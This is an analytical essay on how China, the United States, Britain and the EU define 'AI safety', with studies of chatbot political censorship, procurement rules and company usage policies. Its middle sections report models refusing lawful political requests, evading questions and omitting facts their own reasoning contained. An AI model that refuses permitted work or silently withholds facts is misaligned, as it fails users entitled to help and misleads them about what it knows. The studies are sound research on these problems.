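Observers who think China and the West are converging on AI safety often cite a December 2024 pledge by 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, to test their models for severe dangers and be open about their limits. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) found strong similarities to the commitments that mostly Western companies had made in Seoul in May 2024, including some identical wording. He called this a "surprising consensus" among leading developers. Sheehan argues that the phrase "AI safety" in Chinese policy documents has begun to include international concerns, especially about existential risk.

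Singer also noted differences. The Seoul text focuses on thresholds, which are levels of danger that a company should not cross, and on what the company will do if a model reaches one. The Chinese pledge has more on protecting data and infrastructure and a separate line on open-source models. Singer suggested that strict thresholds may have looked too restrictive while Beijing was trying to encourage the industry.

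In his article for the China Media Project, Colville accepts that dialogue about catastrophe is worthwhile but thinks the pledge misleads foreigners. He points out that ten of the 17 signatories had input into GB/T 45654-2025 and that drafts had been circulating since at least February 2024. The companies therefore knew what "AI safety" meant to their regulator when they signed. He concludes that the standard, which puts political security first, is probably a fair guide to what the pledge means by the term.

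The overlap is good evidence that Chinese companies work under a political definition of safety, but it doesn't show that they used that definition in the pledge. Any company would want to help write a rule it must obey, whatever it thinks of the rule. The same engineers can screen a model for separatism because the regulator demands it and test it for help with chemical weapons because they are afraid of those weapons. Colville's reading also doesn't explain the similarities to the Seoul text.

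His argument about priorities is stronger. A chatbot that fails the content tests may not reach the public, while a company that neglects its pledge risks little more than embarrassment. Much of the evidence that Chinese priorities are changing also comes from Concordia AI, which the China Media Project later named among the groups that amplify Beijing's promises. The China Media Project urged readers to measure those promises against unresolved safety failures. That is sensible advice, though Concordia also supplied the unflattering figure about the five developers.

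The two camps disagree less than they appear to, because one mainly describes what Chinese experts and companies have begun to worry about, and the other describes what the state enforces. Singer connected the two by noting that the industry alliance behind the pledge works under the guidance of China's industry ministry, and that its earlier recommendations fed into binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the pledge also led to binding rules, a company might one day have to show before filing that its model will not help anyone make a pathogen. Colville's objection would then be much weaker. The eight proposed standards for agents may be a move toward such a requirement, but the test Chinese chatbots must pass today still includes at least 400 questions on core socialist values and no required question about pathogens.

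## Do these definitions change what AI models say?

Chinese-made models do respond differently on subjects that Chinese rules protect, and some of the differences are large. It is less clear how much of the difference the rules cause, and American models do some of the same things.

In July 2025 the China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. In the sample questions that Colville examined, such efforts come under "undermining national unity". Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 recommended none and replied that the government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some programmes, along with government-sponsored ones. When asked a sample question about Taiwan's democratisation, GLM-4.5 answered that there was no such thing. The test is only illustrative, because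 it used just a few prompts and no non-Chinese model for comparison.

### One request, two countries

The best-designed experiment so far does not require taking a position on Uyghurs or Taiwan. For *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 72 requests in which an ordinary citizen asks for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity. They made three versions of each, changing only the city names and the word for the government. The table shows the share of the English requests refused by four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four American models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash).

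| Developers | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in invented cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when the same request named Chinese cities instead, it directed the user to official channels.

The Chinese models also refused requests to mobilise other people much more often than requests to express a political view (60 per cent against 33 per cent). Even when the request supported the government, refusals rose from 24 per cent for expressing a view to 54 per cent for mobilising others. Political scientists had earlier found that censors of Chinese social media tolerate a good deal of criticism but remove posts that could lead people to act together. This evidence suggests that the call to stop work on Monday in the warehouse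 worker's leaflet would be more likely to trigger a refusal than the complaint about overtime. However, organising something nonpolitical raised refusals by only 8 percentage points, and a pay dispute falls somewhere between political and nonpolitical organising.

The models refused more requests than that fear of crowds would require. They turned down 42 per cent of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone. Yet when Liu and colleagues asked them to classify such requests, three of the four models correctly labelled them non-mobilising 95 per cent of the time. Fear of the regulator may explain the refusals, though the experiment cannot show that it does.

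Comparing the two countries' models as groups gave a much weaker result. Liu and colleagues tested whether Chinese models are especially reluctant to help with political harms, such as rigging an election, compared with other harms of similar severity. They found a gap of 18 points, but about 17 of the 70 possible ways of dividing the eight models into two groups of four would have produced a gap at least as large. The gap disappeared without GPT-4o and Gemini. It is therefore more accurate to say that Chinese models refuse more when the subject is politics in China than to say that they refuse more in general.

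### Refusing, deflecting and misinforming

Other studies ask models for information. *InfoOps Bench* (July 2026), a benchmark on propaganda requests, included 50 claims that are critical of China but well documented in Western reporting. It reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of harmless requests and 18 per cent of those about China. A model can therefore score well on resisting propaganda partly by avoiding a subject.

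The most careful comparison of factual answers uses older models. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested nine models from 2023 and 2025 on 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases asking each question 100 times. In Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 per cent (ChatGLM) and 60 per cent (BaiChuan) of the questions; DeepSeek refused about 36 per cent. None of the five American models refused more than 3 per cent. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so Chinese developers' technical limits cannot explain all of it.

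The accuracy results are more mixed. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models tested, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within the American range. One Chinese model wrongly described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, call refusals and error messages "hard censorship" and the silent omission of important facts "soft censorship". Soft censorship seems to be more common in Chinese. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, 23 per cent of the political answers evaded the request without refusing it, compared with 2 per cent in English. The increase in refusals for requests set in China was about 62 percentage points in English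 and about 20 in Chinese. Counting the evasions as refusals removed only part of that difference.

The content standard's limit on refusals gives companies a reason to prefer models that dodge questions over models that refuse them. Results from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, are consistent with this. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in December 2025, found that the model agreed with about 26 per cent of a list of Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. However, Pan and Xu found somewhat more outright refusals in Chinese than in English, so the pattern may depend on the models or the type of question.

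The official line also appears in answers about other countries. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, Kimi switched to Party messaging in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics such as human rights or ethnic minorities abroad, and DeepSeek in about a quarter. Sometimes the answer did not mention the country the user had asked about.

### Training data, fine-tuning or filter?

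A model's politics can come from three places. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous collection of text. In post-training, which includes safety fine-tuning, the company teaches it which answers to prefer. Finally, the online service may place a filter between the model and its users.

Filters are the easiest to detect, because researchers can send the same question by two routes. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) did this with questions about company accounts. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 of them through its maker Moonshot's service and answered all 20 through an intermediary. A line about disruption from "Hong Kong protest" in Ralph Lauren's annual report set off the filters of both Moonshot and Zhipu. Moonshot also blocked 55 of the 200 prompts about China that *InfoOps Bench* sent to the newer Kimi K3.

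Some refusals come from the model itself rather than from the company's filters. Many Chinese models have open weights, so anyone can download them and run them without the company's service. *R1dacted* (2025) studied refusals built into DeepSeek-R1, using 10,030 prompts that R1 tended to censor. DeepSeek's V3 model censored only about 13 per cent of them, so two models from one company can differ a great deal. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity in both R1 and Qwen3 that the paper associates with alignment to the Chinese government.

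Outsiders can partly change the political behavior trained into a model's weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes edited versions of R1 that answer political questions and lose little of their other abilities. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that a DeepSeek model denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while a second model trained from it said there was. But a model that stops refusing may still be slanted, as *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) found on Taiwan.

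Separating the effects of pretraining from those of post-training is harder. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven small open models before and after post-training. They described incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China before post-training and favoured it by odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards. All three Western models became less favourable to China, while three of the four Chinese models became more favourable.

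Seven models is a very small sample, and chance alone would produce a result this lopsided about one time in eight. Qwen was also the only model that ended up clearly on China's side. But its change is hard to attribute to Chinese training data, because the neutral version had already learned from the same data.

Training data can still affect what models say. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) further trained Llama 2, an American model whose original training data included little Chinese text, on 6,400 news articles scripted by the Chinese state. Almost 80 per cent of the time, the retrained model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to Beijing than the original model's. They also matched 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents in a large public training set to state-coordinated media, and up to 24 per cent of those that mentioned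 particular leaders or institutions.

These two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. As Bladon and Bent concede, a model may pick up a slant from state media in pretraining without showing it on a multiple-choice test. Post-training may then bring out that slant or suppress it.

Neither study shows that Chinese AI regulation is responsible. Pan and Xu's only suggestive evidence is that ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. But ChatGLM also came out of a university, which may explain its openness just as well. A proper test would require a company to train the same model with and without the rules, which nobody outside the companies can do.

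### What American and European models do

This also happens with American models. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Its researchers asked them, in English and from an Australian internet address, for protest flyers and satirical poems about the authorities of ten places. Five of these places punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five generally do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). On average, the models refused 34 per cent of requests about the first five and 14 per cent about the others.

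| Model | Refusals, restrictive places | Refusals, permissive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

On this test DeepSeek looks like an ordinary American model, though the researchers ran it on American cloud services with the added filters switched off. Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticise the King of Thailand and cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarch, which do not bind a user in Australia. (The Board warns that a model's stated reasons are a poor guide to the real cause.)

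A decent defence of such caution is that someone who hands out that flyer in Bangkok may go to prison, and the model has no information about where the user will take it. This doesn't explain the refusals about Taiwan, where criticising the president is legal and routine. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5 per cent of the requests about Taiwan and 47.5 per cent of those about the other four permissive places. The models that never refused also show that the developers had a choice.

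Part of the cause may be state media in the training data. Waight and colleagues put the same political questions to American models in Chinese and in English, and an AI judge rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable to Beijing 84 per cent of the time for GPT-4o and 88 per cent for Claude Opus. Human judges found the same tendency in GPT-3.5, but no difference between the languages on questions that weren't about China. Across 37 other countries, answers in the local language were generally more favourable to the government where the press was less free. These audits used older models, but Waight and colleagues have since repeated several with newer ones.

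American models have slants too. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) asked models to score policies and varied only which government endorsed them. Gemini gave the same policies an average of 85 with American backing and 50 with Chinese backing. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet also scored policies lower when China or Russia endorsed them, while DeepSeek's scores were about equal for all endorsers. A model that marks policies down only when the West's rivals endorse them is taking sides, even if an endorsement is arguably evidence about what a policy is for.

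In domestic politics, most tests place Western models left of centre. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and the French model Mistral Large, a well-known political quiz in English, Spanish and French. All five scored on the economic left in every language, though their exact positions varied. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) finds that the measured slant depends on the test. It also discusses a claim by Buyl and colleagues that models reflect their creators' ideology, with Chinese models favouring centralised government and Western models favouring liberal democracy.

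Mistral's answers don't fit neatly into a division by bloc. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), they supported the Chinese government's position on two questions, including the building of artificial islands, while DeepSeek's answers did so on four.

Overall refusal rates do not show which subjects a company treats as unsafe. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested models on material from Wikipedia between July and September 2025. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 per cent of the time, DeepSeek (in English) 2.5 per cent and GPT-5 1.2 per cent. DeepSeek's sensitive subjects included free speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals, while GPT-5's included political animosity and political discourse in general.

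### Whose standard of truth?

Many of these numbers depend on someone's list of correct answers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives. American officials decided which narratives were misleading, and the Commerce Secretary used the announcement to declare that "American AI dominates". The list may be fair, but a Chinese official would not accept it and could draw up a similar list of Washington's narratives.

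CAISI may also have stopped publishing such results. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered five domains, according to NIST, and none was political. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to the Commerce Department in August that findings on content manipulation "are no longer being published".

Scores on Taiwan's status have a similar weakness. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a benchmark on Taiwan's sovereignty, but Beijing and Taipei would mark the same answer differently. The scores American companies give their own models deserve the same suspicion. Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that Anthropic reported 94 per cent for Claude's political even-handedness on a test that Anthropic designed.

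Other results do not depend on who grades the answers. An answer that calls Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist is wrong by any government's standard. Pan and Xu required an answer about Gao Yu to say that she is a journalist who was arrested, and Chinese state television itself reported her arrest. Beijing and its critics disagree about what to call the events in Tiananmen Square but agree that they happened in 1989, so a chatbot that will not give the year is withholding a fact both sides accept.

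Researchers can avoid an outside standard by comparing a model's outputs with each other. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) checked DeepSeek's answers against the reasoning it wrote beforehand, and found facts in the reasoning that were missing from the answers. The experiment with swapped city names and the comparisons between languages use the same approach.

Even these methods can show only that a model treats two cases differently, not that it should treat them alike. A Chinese regulator could accept that the four Chinese models refused 86 per cent of the requests set in China and conclude that the safety rules were working.

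## Do Western uses of "AI safety" carry political values too?

American and European officials also use their own political values to decide what "AI safety" covers, and in 2025 they did so unusually openly. Britain and the United States removed "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes within four months of each other and set out what the institutes would now work on. The European Union kept a much longer list of things to protect, which is also a political choice. It is harder to say whether these choices are the same kind as China's.

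### Britain drops bias from the list

When the British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it promised to explore every risk, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

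Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new remit a significant departure. Both accounts could be right if the institute had promised to explore bias but never done much about it. Critics cared more about the direction of the change. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported the worries of Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, thought the government was turning towards using AI in defence.

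Ten days later Kyle gave a better explanation. In a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said that the team's work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination" and that other parts of his department dealt with those problems. This is a decent argument for dividing up the work, because people who test whether a model can help make a pathogen have no special authority to decide what is discriminatory, and they may keep more people's trust if they don't try. On this account, Britain still had a policy on bias but no longer treated it as part of AI safety.

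The items that stayed on the list were political too. Kyle promised to protect citizens from people who would use AI "against our institutions, democratic values, and way of life", which makes a political system one of the things being protected. If "socialist" replaced "democratic", the sentence would come close to the Chinese idea of political security.

### The United States and "woke AI"

On 3 June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the American institute CAISI, the centre that later tested DeepSeek and Kimi. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The statement said CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, defend American technology against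 burdensome foreign regulation, and help the United States dominate international AI standards. The last two duties protect an industry's position in the world, which is a normal aim for a commerce department but an unusual one for a safety institute.

Some observers saw more continuity than change. MacKenzie wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name. He was largely right about the testing of dangerous capabilities, but the bigger changes came in July.

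On 23 July 2025 the White House published its *2025 AI Action Plan*. The plan told NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its voluntary guide to managing AI risks. That guide, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), had included communities, society, the environment and "the planet" among the things AI might harm, and it made managing harmful bias one mark of a trustworthy system. CSET noted that the guide doesn't specifically mention misinformation. In August 2026 NIST's website still described the revision as in progress.

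Another order President Trump signed the same day has had more practical effect. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not slant its answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI", and its developer must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

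The order speaks of "trustworthy" AI rather than safe AI, but it too specifies what to protect (the accuracy of answers), from what (ideology), and who judges compliance (the agency that buys the model). It calls DEI an "existential threat to reliable AI", which is almost a textbook securitising move.

The order's best example is a real failure, in which an image generator changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers. A rule requiring accuracy would have covered this without mentioning DEI. But the order's definition of DEI also includes incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which many social scientists use and others dispute. The order therefore treats one side's concepts as ideology while requiring neutrality between ideologies. At the signing, Trump said that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to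 Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Even R Street's favorable review of the Action Plan, *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, counted its provisions on ideological bias as unnecessary regulation.

The order covers only what the government buys, and it says the government should hesitate to regulate what private customers get. A company can meet the neutrality requirement by being open about the judgments in its model, for example by disclosing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything.

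### From an order to contract terms

Officials spent much of 2026 turning the two principles into contract terms. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules and create a way for staff to report answers that break the principles. If a company refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The memo suggests that agencies ask whether a company has modified its model to comply with another government's regulations. It expires in December 2027 unless it is renewed. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) told its contracting staff how to apply the principles.

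In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, drafted a contract clause that would have barred AI systems from refusing requests because of a company's own discretionary policies. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares this with the June draft, which removed that ban and no longer named DEI, but was stricter on neutrality. The June draft required companies to "ensure" neutrality, rather than only make commercial efforts toward it. It also let the government test models against benchmarks that it would keep secret unless it acted on the results.

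Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that complained (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version of the clause took effect on 19 October. It dropped the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" and most uses of the phrase "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Companies must make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually. The government kept the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend a model at any time.

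One day later, the Pentagon sent its own buyers a memo based on the original principles and told them that compliance was mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A company could therefore have read two American accounts of what a neutral model has to do in the same week.

### Europe protects rights

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, aims to provide a high level of protection not only for safety but also for health and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment. Much of what US policymakers debate as bias and ideology is a question of rights in the EU.

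The Act also differs in that the dangers it covers include the state. It bans social scoring, in which an authority or a company treats people worse in one part of life because of their behaviour in another. It also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for cases such as missing children and terrorist threats. However, it does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, where citizens may have most to fear from the state.

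For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act adds the idea of systemic risk, a danger that comes from a model's unusual capabilities and could spread widely. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 names four that companies must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An early draft also listed large-scale discrimination. The final code dropped it from the list, although companies must still look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

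| | Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source | Remit of the AI Security Institute | CAISI's remit and federal purchasing rules | AI Act and code of practice |
| What it protects | Citizens, national security, democratic institutions | National security, American industry, accurate and "neutral" answers | Health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law, the environment |
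| Dangers it names | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime, possibly the models themselves | Weapons, cyberattacks, foreign influence, "ideological dogmas" | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, some uses by the state |
| Where bias belongs | Elsewhere in government | Mainly a problem of ideology | A matter of rights |

All three governments worry about weapons and cyberattacks, but they disagree about whether a biased answer is a safety problem, a problem for someone else to handle, or evidence of the wrong politics.

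### Catastrophe, or every harm?

Researchers similarly dispute the boundaries of their own field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argued for the broad definition in *What Is AI Safety?*. They think that a line between catastrophes and other harms is arbitrary, and that people should judge any effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reached a related conclusion in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of published research that found a great deal of practical work on present-day systems, such as making models harder to fool and finding out how they reach their answers.

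Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh object to tying AI safety closely to existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. This association may put off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, give the public a false picture of the field, and turn people who doubt the extreme predictions against safety measures they would otherwise accept.

There is still a good case for the narrow boundary. A society can repair a biased system and at least partly compensate the people it wronged, but nobody can do either after an extinction. Specialists in discrimination law and privacy were also at work long before anyone founded an AI safety institute, while few people were studying how an AI system might escape human control. If AI safety covers every harm, its researchers may neglect loss of control, which few others study.

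Limiting "AI safety" to catastrophes excludes harms such as a faulty screening system rejecting thousands of tenants, however large their combined losses. The narrower definition is still political, because people disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. Under China's security doctrine, the fall of the Communist Party would be one, but some Chinese citizens would consider it a liberation.

The broad boundary leaves out very little, so it brings in every dispute over what counts as harm. To someone who thinks DEI is harmful, research on removing it from models is safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could answer that only real harms count, but someone has to decide which harms are real, and that person may work for the government.

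Governments have not followed either side. Britain's list includes fraud, which is rarely catastrophic, and excludes bias, which is often harmful.

### Is the comparison with China a false equivalence?

Critics would call it a false equivalence to say that every government labels whatever it dislikes unsafe and that Beijing is just more candid about it. They would argue that Western and Chinese uses of "AI safety" can both carry political values without being alike. Three comparisons help to test this objection.

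One difference is whether the rules list criticism of the government as a harm. China's content standard lists harm to the national image, which can cover ordinary criticism. The British remit, the American purchasing rules and the European code list nothing comparable, and the warehouse worker's leaflet would be allowed under all three. The Oversight Board found that American models sometimes refuse to criticise governments, but none of these rules requires them to.

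The "woke AI" order comes closest to restricting criticism of the state. Saying that American institutions are systemically racist is such a criticism, and a company whose model volunteered it might get into trouble with a federal buyer. But on this point the United States still differs from China in kind, because the order lets a model give the argument to a user who asks for it and doesn't cover models sold to other customers. Companies may decide that it is cheaper to train one cautious model for everyone, which would spread the effect, but the order doesn't require that.

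The second comparison is whether courts, the press and elections can change the definition. Consultation alone does little to distinguish the systems, since Alibaba publicly asked Chinese regulators for looser rules much as Nvidia and Microsoft lobbied the GSA. But Chinese voters can't remove the party that the standard protects, and Chinese courts answer to that party. American voters choose the president, who can cancel the order on "woke AI" with a signature. Kyle's "democratic values" also differ from China's political security in this respect, because a working democracy gives people a way to remove the government that is defending it.

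The West looks weakest on the third comparison, what happens to a company that disagrees. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth then formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the court's opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) reports that the GSA removed Anthropic from its contract programmes, and Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* adds that all federal agencies were ordered to stop using the company's technology.

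Losing every federal customer is a harsh penalty for refusing one department's terms, even though a government is entitled to choose its suppliers. In September, an appeals court ruled two to one that the Pentagon had ample support for seeing a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought on 20 November that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

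European penalties can be severe too. The European Commission can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover and can order a model off the market. Refusing to sign the voluntary code has much milder consequences. Meta declined to sign it in 2025 and stayed in the European market, though it still has to comply with the Act.

The penalties therefore differ in degree, and in Anthropic's case the difference is not very reassuring. The difference in how far a company can challenge a penalty is more fundamental. Anthropic sued the defence department, publicly criticised its decision and persuaded one of three appeal judges, all while selling Claude to other customers. A Chinese company can in principle take a regulator to court, but it would be asking judges under the Party's leadership to rule on content that the Party considers a threat to itself.

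A Chinese official could fairly reply that if elections can change what "safety" means, then in a democracy the word means whatever the most recent winners wanted. President Biden's policy stressed protection against unlawful discrimination, and Brookings describes Trump's view as the inverse. A company that worked to remove racial bias from its model in 2024 may have had to explain in 2026 that it had not added ideology. By contrast, China's list of 31 risks has stayed the same since 2024, so companies could plan around it.

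This reply shows that Western definitions are political and sometimes unstable, but not that they are political in the same way, because people who dislike the current American definition can campaign against it and may win. That does little to help anyone the definition harms in the meantime, and an election may not produce a better definition.

The reply also overstates how much elections have changed the institutes' work. A Conservative government founded the British institute and a Labour government renamed it. The American one began under Biden and continued under Trump. After these changes of government, both institutes kept testing whether AI models could help people build biological weapons or break into computers.

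## Who decides what counts as misuse?

Misuse means breaking someone's rule about proper use, so what counts as misuse depends on whose rule applies. Companies write such rules for their own models, states write them for the people they govern, and a state that buys a model may want to replace the company's rules with its own. These authorities clashed several times in 2025 and 2026.

### Two companies' lists

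Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who uses its model, Claude. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in such documents. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect eight days later. Both companies restrict surveillance, political influence and weapons work, but their limits differ.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No tracking people without consent, facial recognition, predictive policing or picking out content for a government to censor | No live biometric identification in public places, face databases without consent or social scoring |
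| Political influence | No false claims, fake accounts or hidden sponsors | No election interference, lobbying or mass-produced campaign messages, even honest ones |
| Weapons | No designing, making or operating weapons, including targeting | No developing, buying or using weapons |
| Government customers | Anthropic may agree different limits by contract if it judges the safeguards adequate | Security and police uses need OpenAI's approval |

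A candidate for mayor might ask for 10,000 truthful letters to voters, each labelled as written by AI. Anthropic's rules would allow this, since they forbid deception but not persuasion. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* would prohibit it, because OpenAI counts any "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure as campaigning. Anthropic is protecting voters from lies, while OpenAI also wants to keep its models out of large-scale campaigning. Both choices are defensible, and a candidate who dislikes one company's rules can try the other company.

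Anthropic also forbids users to violate "any other applicable laws or regulations in your jurisdiction". Governments therefore decide part of what counts as misuse. In a country that bans strikes, a warehouse worker who asks Claude to improve a leaflet calling for one may be breaking Anthropic's rules, although no other rule on the list prohibits the leaflet.

### When the user is a government

OpenAI has applied its rules several times to people who seemed to be working for the Chinese state. In February 2025 it described a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, that wrote sales pitches and fixed code for a tool to monitor social media (OpenAI, 2025). eWeek's *OpenAI Finds Evidence AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT* reports that the operators claimed to have used the tool to send Chinese security services live reports on protests in the West. The tool seemed to run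 on other companies' models, so losing the accounts probably did not disable it.

In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported further cases, in which it banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government entities. Some of their users had asked for proposals for large systems to monitor social media. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes another group that wanted help designing monitoring systems and cartoons attacking American tariffs. The public evidence in all these cases is OpenAI's own interpretation of its logs, and someone writing a sales pitch may exaggerate what a tool can do.

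OpenAI listed the October cases under "authoritarian abuses of AI" and said the accounts had broken its policies on national security uses. But OpenAI doesn't regard national security work as misuse in itself. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a contract with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026. So OpenAI objected to the Chinese requests partly because of who was asking and what they would do with the answers.

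In its principles for working with governments, OpenAI says it will support uses that "strengthen democratic governance" and won't support mass domestic surveillance or attempts to evade legal oversight. It has a principled reason for this distinction, since a police force that has to justify itself to independent courts is less dangerous with a monitoring tool than one that doesn't.

But the word "domestic" narrows this a good deal. OpenAI describes its Pentagon contract as having the same limit on domestic surveillance. This limit wouldn't protect social media users in Chengdu from an American agency, because monitoring them would be foreign intelligence. Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon similarly prohibited mass surveillance of Americans but permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. A Chinese official could fairly point out that both companies wrote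 their limits to protect Americans.

### China's campaign against AI abuse

The Chinese state uses the word *lanyong* (滥用), which can mean "abuse" or "misuse" and is also the verb for officials abusing their power. On 30 April 2025 the internet regulator, the CAC, began a three-month campaign against the *lanyong* of AI technology. *China launches special crackdown on abuse of AI technology* (2025), an article in the state-run China Daily, uses "abuse" in the headline and "misuse" in the text.

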